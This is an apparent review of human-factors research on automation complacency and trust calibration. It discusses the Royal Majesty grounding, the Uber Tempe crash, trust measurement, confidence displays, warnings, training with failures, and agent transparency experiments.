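In a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment from manual work to the most automated, and correlated the ranks with the results on a scale from −1 to 1. More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (0.51), but worse performance when it failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). It was also associated with lower situation awareness (−0.29) and lower workload (−0.24), though the workload result narrowly missed statistical significance.

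The losses were most likely to appear when the automation went from helping people interpret information to choosing what to do. A system that only highlights a suspicious sonar echo keeps the operator thinking about what it means for the mission, while one that also picks the response does not. The evidence on breakdowns is limited, because only about half of the 18 experiments tested a return to manual work, and some of those found no loss.

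These experiments last hours at most, so they provide little evidence about skills that decay over months. A September 2026 commentary from Bangor University cites a 2025 study of doctors who routinely used AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Their detection rate was 28.4 percent before they had the AI and 22.4 percent when they worked without it after a period of regular use. If the AI caused the whole drop, they were missing about a fifth of what they would once have found. A before-and-after comparison can't establish that it did, since the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed.

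### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at midday on 9 June 1995. About an hour later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the GPS receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without accounting for drift from wind and current. The receiver chirped for one second and then displayed "SOL" and "DR" in very small characters. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat.

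The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to check for that mark. The autopilot kept steering by the false positions while the wind and sea pushed the ship off its track by about half a nautical mile every hour. After about 34 hours (summaries often say 24), the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

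Throughout this time, the officers checked the ship's position by plotting it on a chart every hour, as the master required. But they read each position from the failed GPS receiver, so the chart was bound to agree with the electronic map. The chance *d* that such a check would reveal this fault was zero unless the officer noticed the small letters next to the coordinates, which none of them did, although they all knew what the letters meant.

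They also relied on an alarm that sounded when the GPS position and the autopilot's dead-reckoned position differed by more than 200 metres. It had worked during earlier GPS faults. But once the GPS receiver also switched to dead reckoning, both calculations used the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed and the alarm did not sound.

A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, showed the correct position when the ship grounded, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer testified that he had compared the Loran-C and GPS positions at 17:00 and 18:00 on the last day and found them about a mile apart, but the real gap by then was probably more than ten miles. The investigators concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems. After three and a half years of reliable GPS, the officers may have thought it unnecessary.

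In the last hours, the officers explained away the evidence in front of them. The chief officer saw a radar echo where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes and assumed it was that buoy, although sunset glare kept him from confirming it by eye. The echo probably came from a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. When lookouts then reported red lights that should not have been visible from the traffic lanes, and later blue and white water ahead, the second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing.

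The *Royal Majesty*'s officers were, in the NTSB's phrase, "sailing the map display", and looking at it more often would only have made them more confident. In the flight simulator, by contrast, people failed to look at gauges that would have shown them the truth. The officers needed a check that did not depend on the GPS, such as the Loran-C or the ship's depth alarm. Someone had left the depth alarm at its harbour setting of zero. At the usual three metres, it might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

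The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first in its statement of probable cause, followed by their training and the design of the bridge system. The officers did rely too much on the system, but its design better explains why the error went unnoticed for 34 hours. The receiver could be connected to an external alarm, but the installer left the connection unused. A loud alarm that someone had to switch off would have alerted the officers soon after they left Bermuda, whatever their attitude to automation.

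### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat behind the wheel. The NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), sets out the last seconds:

| Time before impact | What happened |
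|---|---|
| 6 s | The driver looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | The car's sensors detected the woman |
| 2 to 4 s | Time an attentive driver would have had to notice her and begin to respond |
| 1.2 s | The software recognised that a collision was imminent |
| About 1 s | The driver looked up |
| 0.2 s | The car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 s | The driver began to steer |

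The software kept changing its classification of the woman between vehicle, bicycle and "other". It discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. When it finally detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had built in this delay in case the danger was a false alarm, and to let the driver take over if it was real. The design therefore relied most on the driver when the software had failed.

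Records from a video service showed that the driver's account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She was looking down for 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. On an earlier pass along the same road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

Moray and Inagaki's objection is weak here because the job had a clear standard. Safety drivers had to watch the road continuously, with their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake. The NTSB called the driver's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but she was watching television at work, which someone might equally call misconduct.

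The job seems to have encouraged it. Over about ten months, Uber had identified 18 other safety drivers who broke its phone policy, even though supervisors rarely reviewed the videos from the cameras inside the cars. The drivers' experience also gave them little reason to worry. This driver had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Uber had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents in that mode. Most involved another vehicle running into the test car, and the test car was the striking vehicle in only two. A driver who looked away would nearly always have faced no consequences, so looking away would have felt safer after each uneventful trip.

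Uber had also removed two safeguards that would have made her inattention matter less. Until about five months before the crash, each car carried a second employee, who made notes on the system and could also spot hazards or tell the driver to put the phone away. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

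The NTSB concluded that the company had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency or developed effective measures against it. By 2018 there were decades of evidence that many people in the driver's position would stop watching. Dekker's criticism applies less to the NTSB's finding about the company than to the diagnosis of the driver, because the finding doesn't depend on knowing her state of mind.

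### Supervising cars since Tempe

Ordinary car owners do a similar job without the training. Many cars can steer and adjust their speed, but the driver must still monitor them constantly. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to crashes of such cars in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. Crash investigations show what can go wrong but not how often, because they leave out drivers who looked away and arrived safely.

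Uber launched a service in London on 3 September 2026 with 15 self-driving cars, each with a paid safety driver in the driver's seat. A Bangor University commentary applies Bainbridge's argument to these drivers: as the cars improve, the drivers drive less and get less practice for the situations the cars can't handle. The argument is plausible, but the commentary includes no measurements of the drivers' attention or skill.

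A good safety record would not show that the safety drivers are supervising well. Suppose each of the 15 cars runs for ten hours a day and makes one dangerous error every 10,000 hours. The fleet would make about five such errors a year. If the drivers caught only half of them, there might be two or three crashes, and in a lucky year none. If the cars were ten times better, even drivers who never watched the road would usually get through a year without a crash. To measure how well the drivers supervise, the companies would have to record where the drivers look, or stage errors on a test track and time their responses.

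## How is trust calibration measured, and do training and confidence displays improve it?

Measuring trust calibration requires data on both the operator's trust and the machine's performance. Many studies record only the operator's trust, which makes remedies hard to judge, because a display that makes people more cautious about everything can look like one that helps them spot errors. Live confidence displays have had mixed results. Well-timed warnings and practice with visible failures look more promising, though most of the evidence comes from short experiments.

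### What trust has to match

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance (what the machine does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A developer may trust a coding agent because its last fifty changes passed review, because it runs the tests before finishing, or because its maker sells it for this kind of work. Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had seen their GPS perform well for years, but they could not tell from that how the receiver would behave without its antenna.

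Besides overall calibration, Lee and See describe "resolution", which is how finely an operator's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and "specificity", which is whether that trust is directed at the right function and changes at the right moment. For example, an inspection drone might be right 95 percent of the time in sunshine and 55 percent in fog, and fly equally often in both. An operator who expects 75 percent in all weathers is right on average but trusts the drone too much in fog. Another who expects 77 percent in sunshine and 73 percent in fog has noticed the difference but badly underestimates it, which is poor resolution. An operator with good specificity would trust the drone's inspections less as soon as fog arrives, without losing trust in its navigation.

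Averages are just as misleading for decisions. Suppose a machine answers 90 of 100 cases correctly and two operators each accept 90 of its answers.

| | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Operator B | 88 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Both operators appear perfectly calibrated because their acceptance rates equal the machine's accuracy, even though Operator A accepts nine tenths of the right answers and nine tenths of the wrong ones, as if choosing the ten rejections at random. If each case has only two possible answers, so that rejecting one means choosing the other, Operator A is right in 82 cases and Operator B in 96. Accepting every answer unread would have given 90 correct results, so Operator A's checking takes time and makes the results worse.

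### What each measure misses

Signal detection theory separates the two operators. It uses *H*, the share of right answers that the operator accepts, and *F*, the share of wrong answers that the operator accepts. A function *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.9) is about 1.28. The operator's sensitivity, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, is

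*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

Operator A has a *d′* of 0 and Operator B a *d′* of about 2.9. A separate number, *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]/2, measures bias, and is more negative the more readily the operator accepts answers of either kind. It is about −1.3 for Operator A and −0.6 for Operator B. A remedy that changes only *c* has made people more or less willing to accept the machine's answers but no better at judging them. (This *d′* is unrelated to the *d* used earlier for the chance that a look reveals a failure.)

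Calculating *d′* requires knowing which answers were wrong and having enough of them. If a machine errs once in 1,000 cases, an operator must work through about 10,000 cases to meet ten errors, and a single lucky catch changes the catch rate by ten percentage points. A high *d′* also doesn't show that the operator understands the machine, because someone who can do the whole task alone will spot the machine's errors without knowing how it works.

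Questionnaires are a much easier way to measure trust. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, describes a 12-item trust scale and a three-item short form that researchers recently validated for current AI. Scores on both changed when experimenters changed how trustworthy a system was, and the short form predicted whether people intended to rely on it. But a high score doesn't show good judgement, since the system may not deserve that trust. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) criticizes much research for still relying on a single overall rating of this kind.

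According to *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, directly assessing trust calibration requires independent evidence of the system's performance. The study didn't measure performance and instead asked users whether their trust matched it. Their answers can't establish calibration, because an operator with badly misplaced trust would presumably also say that it matched.

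People also act in ways that contradict the trust they report. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) considered human experts more trustworthy than AI but used AI more, partly because they could ask it questions without being judged. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) kept stated trust separate from behaviour. Its participants had to flag errors in an AI's reasoning, and the study counted trust as miscalibrated when a participant missed an error and also relied heavily on the answer.

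Acceptance and takeover rates directly measure what operators do, but not why. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of trust in a working automation system, cites experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant in which people used unreliable automation during faults because they couldn't manage by hand. People may also accept an output because they already agree with it. If a developer accepts a fix they were about to write themselves, that shows little reliance on the agent.

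*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure whether people rely on AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. In twenty of them, participants first answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer. This sequential procedure lets researchers distinguish participants who were influenced by the advice from those who already agreed with it. It suits advice better than supervision, because a safety driver can't drive through a junction alone and then go back to see what the car would have done.

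Gaze and checking frequency are more natural measures for a machine that acts by itself. *Why did the Robot do That?* (2017), from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, calls "neglect tolerance", the time users are willing to look away from a robot, a widely used measure of trust. It proposed using gaze-tracking glasses, on the hypothesis that people would watch a more predictable robot less. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) offers some support for this, since operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it. But workload and display quality also affect how often people look, so frequent checks don't prove distrust. An operator may also look at the right gauge without understanding it.

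Physiological measures such as heart rate and brain activity can track changes in trust from moment to moment, but they usually need special equipment. Okamura and Yamada (2020) make this point in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* and instead infer trust from people's choices. If someone uses the machine for a task they could do by hand, they probably expect it to do better than they would. This inference fails when they use the machine only to save effort.

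Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different concepts, but that researchers measure them in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow a machine's predictions. An experiment that uses one number for both can't show that better-matched trust caused better reliance. The distinction may not matter to an employer, since reliance is what prevents or causes accidents, but it should matter to a designer. An operator who rejects good advice for fear of blame needs different help from one who thinks the machine is usually wrong.

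Benk and Sokol also object that calibration assumes there is a known right answer. An inspector can check whether a road has a pothole, but if a developer asks an agent to make a program easier to maintain, two good reviewers may disagree about whether it succeeded. In that case, there may be no accuracy rate for the developer's trust to match. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, which include most of what underwater vehicles and self-driving cars do.

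### How trust changes with experience

Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray ran some of the first experiments on trust in machines, using a simulated pasteurisation plant that people could control by hand or automatically. They report in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) that trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced it, even one that had no effect on the plant's output. People used the automation they trusted and monitored it less.

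These results need some caution because FORRT's replication database lists a 2021 attempt to replicate *Trust in automation. Part II* as a failure. Unlike the original operators, the undergraduates in the new study used automatic control more than manual control. Dependability also predicted their trust better than faith did. Lee's experiments separately support the link between distrust and monitoring.

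Lee's operators took several trials to adjust their trust after a fault. Lee and See describe the adjustment as roughly exponential, with the largest change at the start. A simple version is

new trust = old trust + *k* × (observed reliability − old trust),

where *k* is the share of the gap that the operator closes on each trial. Suppose *k* is 0.3 and a machine's reliability falls from 0.9 to 0.5 for three trials before engineers repair it. The operator's trust falls to 0.78, then 0.70, then 0.64. It is too high throughout the fault. On the first trial after the repair it is still 0.64, which is now much too low, and three good trials later it has only reached 0.81.

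Even this recovery requires the operator to see the machine working. An operator who has switched a pump to manual control usually can't see what the automatic controller would have done. Lee and See suggest this may be one reason trust does not fully recover after a machine improves. Small differences in trust between operators can therefore grow. One operator tries the automation, sees it succeed and uses it more, while a slightly warier one works by hand and never finds out that it works. Similarly, a developer who interrupts an agent at the first doubt doesn't find out whether it would have succeeded.

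Trust depends on the type of failure as well as its size. In experiments that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large constant error. This makes sense because an operator can correct for a constant error, such as a compass that always reads five degrees too high. People also rely on automation that they know has a fault. When automation starts out unreliable and then improves, people trust it less than its later performance justifies.

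Muir and Moray found that distrust spread between functions of the same component, but not to independent components. More recently, however, Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, reported that fighter pilots' trust in one part of a system could affect their trust in the rest. The two findings may be compatible, because a fault in one drone is a good reason to doubt others that run the same software, whereas a sticking pump is little reason to doubt an unrelated heater.

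An operator's choice between automatic and manual control also depends on confidence in their own ability. In Lee's experiments, a model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias explained 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. Operators tended to use manual control when they were confident in themselves and distrusted the automation, and to leave the automation on when they trusted it and lacked self-confidence.

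The pattern persists with current AI. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each additional point of confidence before seeing the AI's advice was associated with 42 percent lower odds of adopting advice that conflicted with the participant's answer. With one more point of confidence, someone who would otherwise adopt such advice half the time would adopt it about 37 percent of the time. Resisting advice when confident is good practice only if confident people are more often right. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system, even though its performance was copied from their own.

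*A Meta-Analysis Of Factors Influencing The Development Of Trust In Automation* (Schaefer, Chen and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies with 164 comparisons. The factors they examined had a medium effect on trust, with an average difference of 0.48 standard deviations. The correlational studies suggest that the machine matters far more than the person, since trust had a correlation of 0.41 with features of the automation but only 0.16 with features of the human. In the comparisons between groups, however, the two effects were almost equal, at 0.53 and 0.49, so the common summary that trust depends mostly on the machine is too strong. The analysis covers what raises or lowers trust, but not what makes it accurate.

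People sometimes follow a machine they have just watched fail. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, by Paul Robinette and colleagues, reports an experiment in which a robot guided people to a meeting room and later guided them out during a staged fire. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the experiment, for which the researchers recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students. On the way in, the robot took some of them to the wrong room and drove in circles, and the experimenter told several others that it had broken down. Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. The robot pointed towards an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway everyone had entered through.

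All the participants followed a robot that had performed badly, although the researchers had expected them to ignore it. They began to question it only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

Each volunteer made a single decision, so the experiment measured whether people accepted directions but could not show how well they tell good directions from bad ones. Some may also have assumed that a university would not put them in danger. Still, the result is an exception to the finding that any sign of incompetence reduces trust. Self-confidence may explain part of the difference, since people in a smoke-filled building trust their own judgement less than people running a familiar plant. Georgia Tech also notes that in simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that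 had made mistakes.

### Do live confidence displays help?

Remedies for miscalibrated trust often fail. Among the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. These counts mix explanations with other methods, and 20 of the 22 studies tested novices, so we can't tell from them which method is best for a trained operator.

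The case for showing a machine's confidence comes largely from aviation. Ice on an aircraft can make it stall, and the right response depends on where the ice is. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew simulated approaches with no aid, a display of the aircraft's icing status, or a display that told them what to do. Accurate information helped, but pilots with an inaccurate aid did worse than those with none, especially when the aid gave commands.

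McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a confidence display with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half of them knew only the overall reliability of a decision aid for icing. The others also saw its continuously updated confidence. The pilots with the live display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working. This is unusually good evidence because the participants were experts and the researchers measured stalls, which directly affect flight safety.

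However, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) note in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* that many of McGuirl and Sarter's pilots made it a rule to reject low-confidence advice, even though some of it was correct. The display may therefore have replaced some misuse of the automation with disuse.

Tatasciore and colleagues ran an experiment in which 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. An automated aid recommended the right vehicle 75 percent of the time. About half of the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that these labels meant a 90 or 60 percent chance of being right. The labels were accurate, but they had no overall effect on sensitivity, bias, speed, workload or trust. Showing how the aid reached its advice did help.

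The students accepted 91 percent of the aid's right answers when it was highly confident and 87 percent when it was somewhat confident. But they rejected only 64 percent of its wrong answers under the stronger label, compared with 74 percent under the weaker one. The stronger label made them more willing to accept advice (*c* moved from −0.23 to −0.53) but no better at judging it (*d′* was about the same in both cases, at 1.80 and 1.87).

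That change in willingness is what an ideal operator would do, since an accurate aid is wrong less often when it reports high confidence, but it improved participants' decisions only slightly. Their acceptance and rejection rates imply that they chose the right vehicle in about 85 percent of missions with labels and 84 percent without, compared with about 83 percent in unaided practice. An aid that is less accurate than its user can add little, even if it reports its confidence accurately. The main benefit may have been speed, since correct decisions took about 11 seconds with the aid and 14 in practice, but experience with the task could also explain that difference.

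The display probably helped McGuirl and Sarter's pilots more because a pilot in icing conditions has less time and more ambiguous evidence than the students, who could check each recommendation against the figures on their screens. If so, the operator of an underwater vehicle should benefit more from a confidence message than a developer who can run the tests. The message could be a percentage, which takes only a few bits to send.

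Operators may also pay little attention to confidence when they have other cues. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied people and AI answering questions together, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer.

### Warnings when reliance looks wrong

A permanent display is easy to overlook. Okamura and Yamada tested a warning that appears only when an operator seems to be relying on a machine too much. Their participants flew a simulated drone along a road and at each checkpoint chose whether to look for potholes themselves or let the drone do it. The drone was right 90 percent of the time for the first six checkpoints, but then a thunderstorm began and the drone's accuracy fell to 50 percent. People who looked for potholes themselves were still right more than 80 percent of the time.

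Everyone could see and hear the storm, and an on-screen indicator showed that the drone's reliability had dropped. The group that received no warnings still inspected only 22 percent of the later checkpoints by hand, not significantly more than the 15 percent in good weather. In the other groups, participants saw a warning if they chose the drone during the storm and had also done so at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. The table covers the six checkpoints at which warnings could appear.

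| Warning | Inspected by hand | *d′* for finding potholes | Correct inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
| Falling tone | 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 63% | 0.92 | 72% |
| Cartoon drone with expressive eyes | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |

Only the written warning produced significantly more manual inspections than no warning. It also significantly improved *d′*, which here measures how well the person and drone together distinguished roads with potholes from roads without them. The differences in the share of correct inspections were not statistically significant. The written message may have worked best because it referred to the participant's choice, while a red triangle was ambiguous.

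The experiment began with 194 people, but 78 flew off the route and did not finish enough inspections, which left only 116 across five groups. The result also doesn't show that the warning corrected anyone's trust. Participants may have just obeyed it, and the weather never cleared, so the experiment couldn't test whether they would go back to using the drone when that was warranted.

Outside the laboratory, the main obstacle is deciding when to warn. The system must detect when the operator would do better than the machine, whereas in the experiment those situations were arranged in advance. Bad weather is easy to detect, but a coding agent that has misunderstood its task may have no sign that anything is wrong, and a warning that depends on the agent's own judgement will then fail too. Too many needless warnings would also teach operators to dismiss them, as happens with false alarms.

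### Training that shows failures

Telling people about a machine's limits before they use it can help them trust it appropriately. Lee and See cite work in which teaching air traffic controllers when decision aids are reliable made their trust more appropriate. In another experiment, pilots who knew that a display predicting aircraft positions was imperfect divided their attention better between the prediction and the raw data. Advertising a machine as perfect makes trust less appropriate, since people who expect no errors may stop using it after the first one.

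Training seems to work better when people see the automation fail than when they are only told that it can. In 2008 Dietrich Manzey's group exposed some participants to failures of the life-support diagnosis aid during training. Those participants later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned, though still incompletely. Practicing the task by hand may also help. In a flight simulation that Lee and See describe, ten minutes of monitoring the engines manually substantially improved people's detection of later automation failures.

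*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on learning from failures. Two hundred people each saw 50 answers from an AI, with its stated confidence, and judged whether each answer was right. Immediately after each judgement, they learned whether the AI was right. The task was supposedly to say which colour of moving dots was more common, but there were equal numbers of each colour, so people could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. The AI was right half the time in every group.

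| How the AI reported its confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant a likely error | 42% | 69% |

People using the overconfident AI accepted 62 percent of its wrong answers at first. By the end, they accepted 19 percent of its wrong answers and 92 percent of its right ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Operators can apparently learn to discount a machine's overconfidence in a few minutes if its confidence still rises and falls with its accuracy.

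Li and Steyvers modelled this learning with an equation that separates overall trust from resolution. If *r* is the AI's reported confidence and *v* is the accuracy that a person expects,

log[*v*/(1 − *v*)] = *b* + *w* × log[*r*/(1 − *r*)].

*b* is the person's baseline trust, and *w* is how strongly they respond to the AI's confidence. After each answer, both change in proportion to the gap between what the person expected and what happened. Someone with an overconfident AI can do well by lowering *b*. With the reversed signal, *w* has to become negative, and 44 percent of that group did not reach 60 percent accuracy over the last 20 trials. Their average *w* ended close to zero, so they had in effect stopped using the AI's confidence without learning to trust the AI more when it was less confident.

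These conditions were close to ideal for learning. In about nine minutes, each participant saw roughly 25 wrong answers and found out about every one. The user of a machine that errs once in 100 cases would need about 2,500 cases to see as many, and may never find out about the errors they accept. A simulator can show trainees more failures, but if the machine fails in half of their exercises, they may expect far too many failures at work. They would learn what its failures look like but would still need to know its real error rate to decide how often to check.

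## Does showing a machine's plans and reasoning reduce the need to watch it?

Displays that show a machine's plans and reasoning often help people decide whether to accept its recommendations. Researchers have rarely measured whether these displays also let people watch the machine less. Much of the evidence comes from the US Army and its university partners, who have studied such displays for pilots, soldiers working with robots, and operators directing several uncrewed vehicles.

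### Three levels of transparency

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed the model behind most of these experiments, usually shortened to SAT. An "agent" here is any robot or program that senses its surroundings and acts on them, so the word covers much more than AI agents. The model sorts what a display can show into three levels, which roughly follow Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection:

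1. the machine's current state, goals and proposed actions;
2. its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account;
3. the outcomes it expects, with their likelihood and uncertainty.

Suppose an operator of several uncrewed vehicles wants one to inspect a target. A level 1 display might show the planning software's proposed route as a dashed line on a map, which turns solid when the operator approves the route. If the software chooses a distant vehicle, the operator can see that choice but not the reason for it.

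An operator can answer that question from the vehicles' icons on a level 2 display. In one design that Chen and colleagues describe, a larger icon means that a vehicle would reach the target sooner, and the icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the task. If the nearest vehicle has a large but faint icon, the operator sees at a glance that it lacks the right equipment. A level 3 display adds the software's predictions. It could show wide margins around a projected path where the prediction is uncertain, and a timeline of when each vehicle should finish.

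Endsley's levels build on each other, since nobody can predict a situation without perceiving it. Chen and colleagues do not require the levels of information in a display to build on each other in this way. An operator in a hurry can skip the reasoning and may need only the proposed action and its expected result.

Chen and colleagues expected operators to need extra effort to read the additional information. Like Sheridan and Hennessy, they warned against expecting transparency to raise trust. They wanted operators to accept the machine's right decisions more often and its wrong ones less often.

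### Do operators make better decisions?

The clearest successes come from IMPACT, prototype software that helps one person direct a mix of uncrewed vehicles. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016) reports an experiment in which the software recommended a plan and a second choice for each mission. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Participants performed better as transparency increased, and neither their workload nor their response time rose.

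*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* describes a similar test, in which participants defended a base with a team of vehicles. They saw the proposed routes alone, the routes with the software's reasoning, or the routes with the reasoning and the uncertainties in the plan. Transparency again improved performance, and it also improved trust calibration.

These are good results for someone whose job is to approve plans. But a planner that is wrong three times in eight is far too unreliable to leave alone. The experiment also required a decision on every mission, so it tested how well people review a machine's proposals and did not measure how long they can safely ignore the machine.

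Showing operators more of a machine's reasoning does not always help them review its suggestions better. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments in which participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles with the help of a program called RoboLeader. Along the way, RoboLeader suggested 18 detours around possible hazards, six of which were wrong. Participants could catch the wrong ones by paying attention to messages from their commander, some of which reported that a hazard had cleared. They also had to watch camera feeds for threats.

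Each experiment had 60 participants in three groups of 20. One group saw only the suggestion, another also saw the reason for it, and the third saw both, plus how many hours old the information behind the reason was. In the first experiment, the map showed hazards on the current route only. In the second, it also showed hazards on the detour, and RoboLeader's reasons were longer and included how it had weighed each hazard.

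| What RoboLeader showed | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6, with the sparse map | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6, with the fuller map |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 1.00 |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 0.90 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of the information | 2.65 | 1.50 |

With the sparse map, people accepted about two thirds fewer wrong suggestions when they were shown a reason, but adding the age of the information removed most of that improvement. This is surprising, because you would expect an old report to make people more suspicious. Wright and colleagues attribute the result to ambiguity. Someone who learns that a report is four hours old still has to work out whether that matters, and may give up and follow the suggestion.

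With the fuller map, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. People who had the fuller map but got no reasons did about as well as people who had the sparse map and got reasons. Wright and colleagues recruited separate participants for the two experiments, so this comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that more information about the surroundings can help an operator as much as more information about the machine's reasoning.

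The fuller map also had a drawback, as participants in the second experiment wrongly rejected between three and four of RoboLeader's twelve good suggestions. Their overall scores were 13.2, 13.3 and 13.4 out of 18 in the three groups. Accepting every suggestion without reading it would have scored 12, so the information and reasoning added little more than one correct decision.

Wright and colleagues treat accepting a wrong suggestion as complacent behaviour, but they also timed the decisions to separate complacency from honest mistakes. The times do not settle which it was, though people in the second experiment don't seem to have accepted suggestions without considering them. Those who saw reasons without the age of the information took about 14 seconds over the wrong suggestions they accepted and 11 seconds over those they rejected, a difference that was not significant. Those who also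 saw the age took about 12.5 seconds over both.

Reviews of the wider literature are more favourable. In the first few years after Chen and colleagues published their model, only about five studies varied the level of transparency and measured its effects, and most came from the same group. Adella Bhaskara and colleagues reviewed the field in 2020 and found that transparency could improve operators' performance, but results for other outcomes were more mixed. Robert Sargent, Brett Walters and Christopher Wickens later conducted a meta-analysis and also found an overall benefit.

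The most useful review on constant supervision is by Koen van de Merwe and colleagues, who found 17 controlled experiments and sorted them by what the operator had to do. Transparency looked promising for people who responded to a machine's proposals and for people who supervised machines and could direct them. Unfortunately, the conclusion did not extend to people who only monitored, which is what safety drivers and operators of submerged vehicles do most of the time.

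Transparency usually helps operators judge a specific recommendation more accurately. It helps less, or not at all, when they can already check the recommendation against other information.

### Do operators understand the situation better?

An Army project called the Autonomous Squad Member developed a small ground robot that travels with a squad of soldiers and reports to them through icons. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, had 45 students monitor a simulated version in three groups of 15. One group saw four coloured icons for the state of the robot's battery, mechanics, communications and perception. The second group also saw areas of the map that would help or endanger the robot, such as rough terrain. The third saw all of this, plus how certain each area was and the robot's predicted state at the end of its route.

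The researchers interrupted the students with questions about the robot. On the four questions compared across all groups, the average scores were 78, 78 and 76 percent. The study's summary reports no significant differences. In the detailed results, a combined test of the four questions was significant, but no comparison of individual groups was. Scores did not steadily improve with the extra information.

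Boyce and colleagues left some questions out of that comparison because the simplest display did not contain the answers. One was why the robot's resources had fallen. Students with the simplest display scored 31 percent on it, while the other groups scored 86 and 79 percent. Leaving it out seems fair to the students, but an operator on a mission would want to know the answer. The result at least confirms that people read and remembered the added information.

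Adding projections did not help further, but the test could hardly have detected any benefit, because none of its eight questions asked the students to predict what would happen next. The questions asked what the robot's state was, what had just happened to it and why, or which resource was of least concern.

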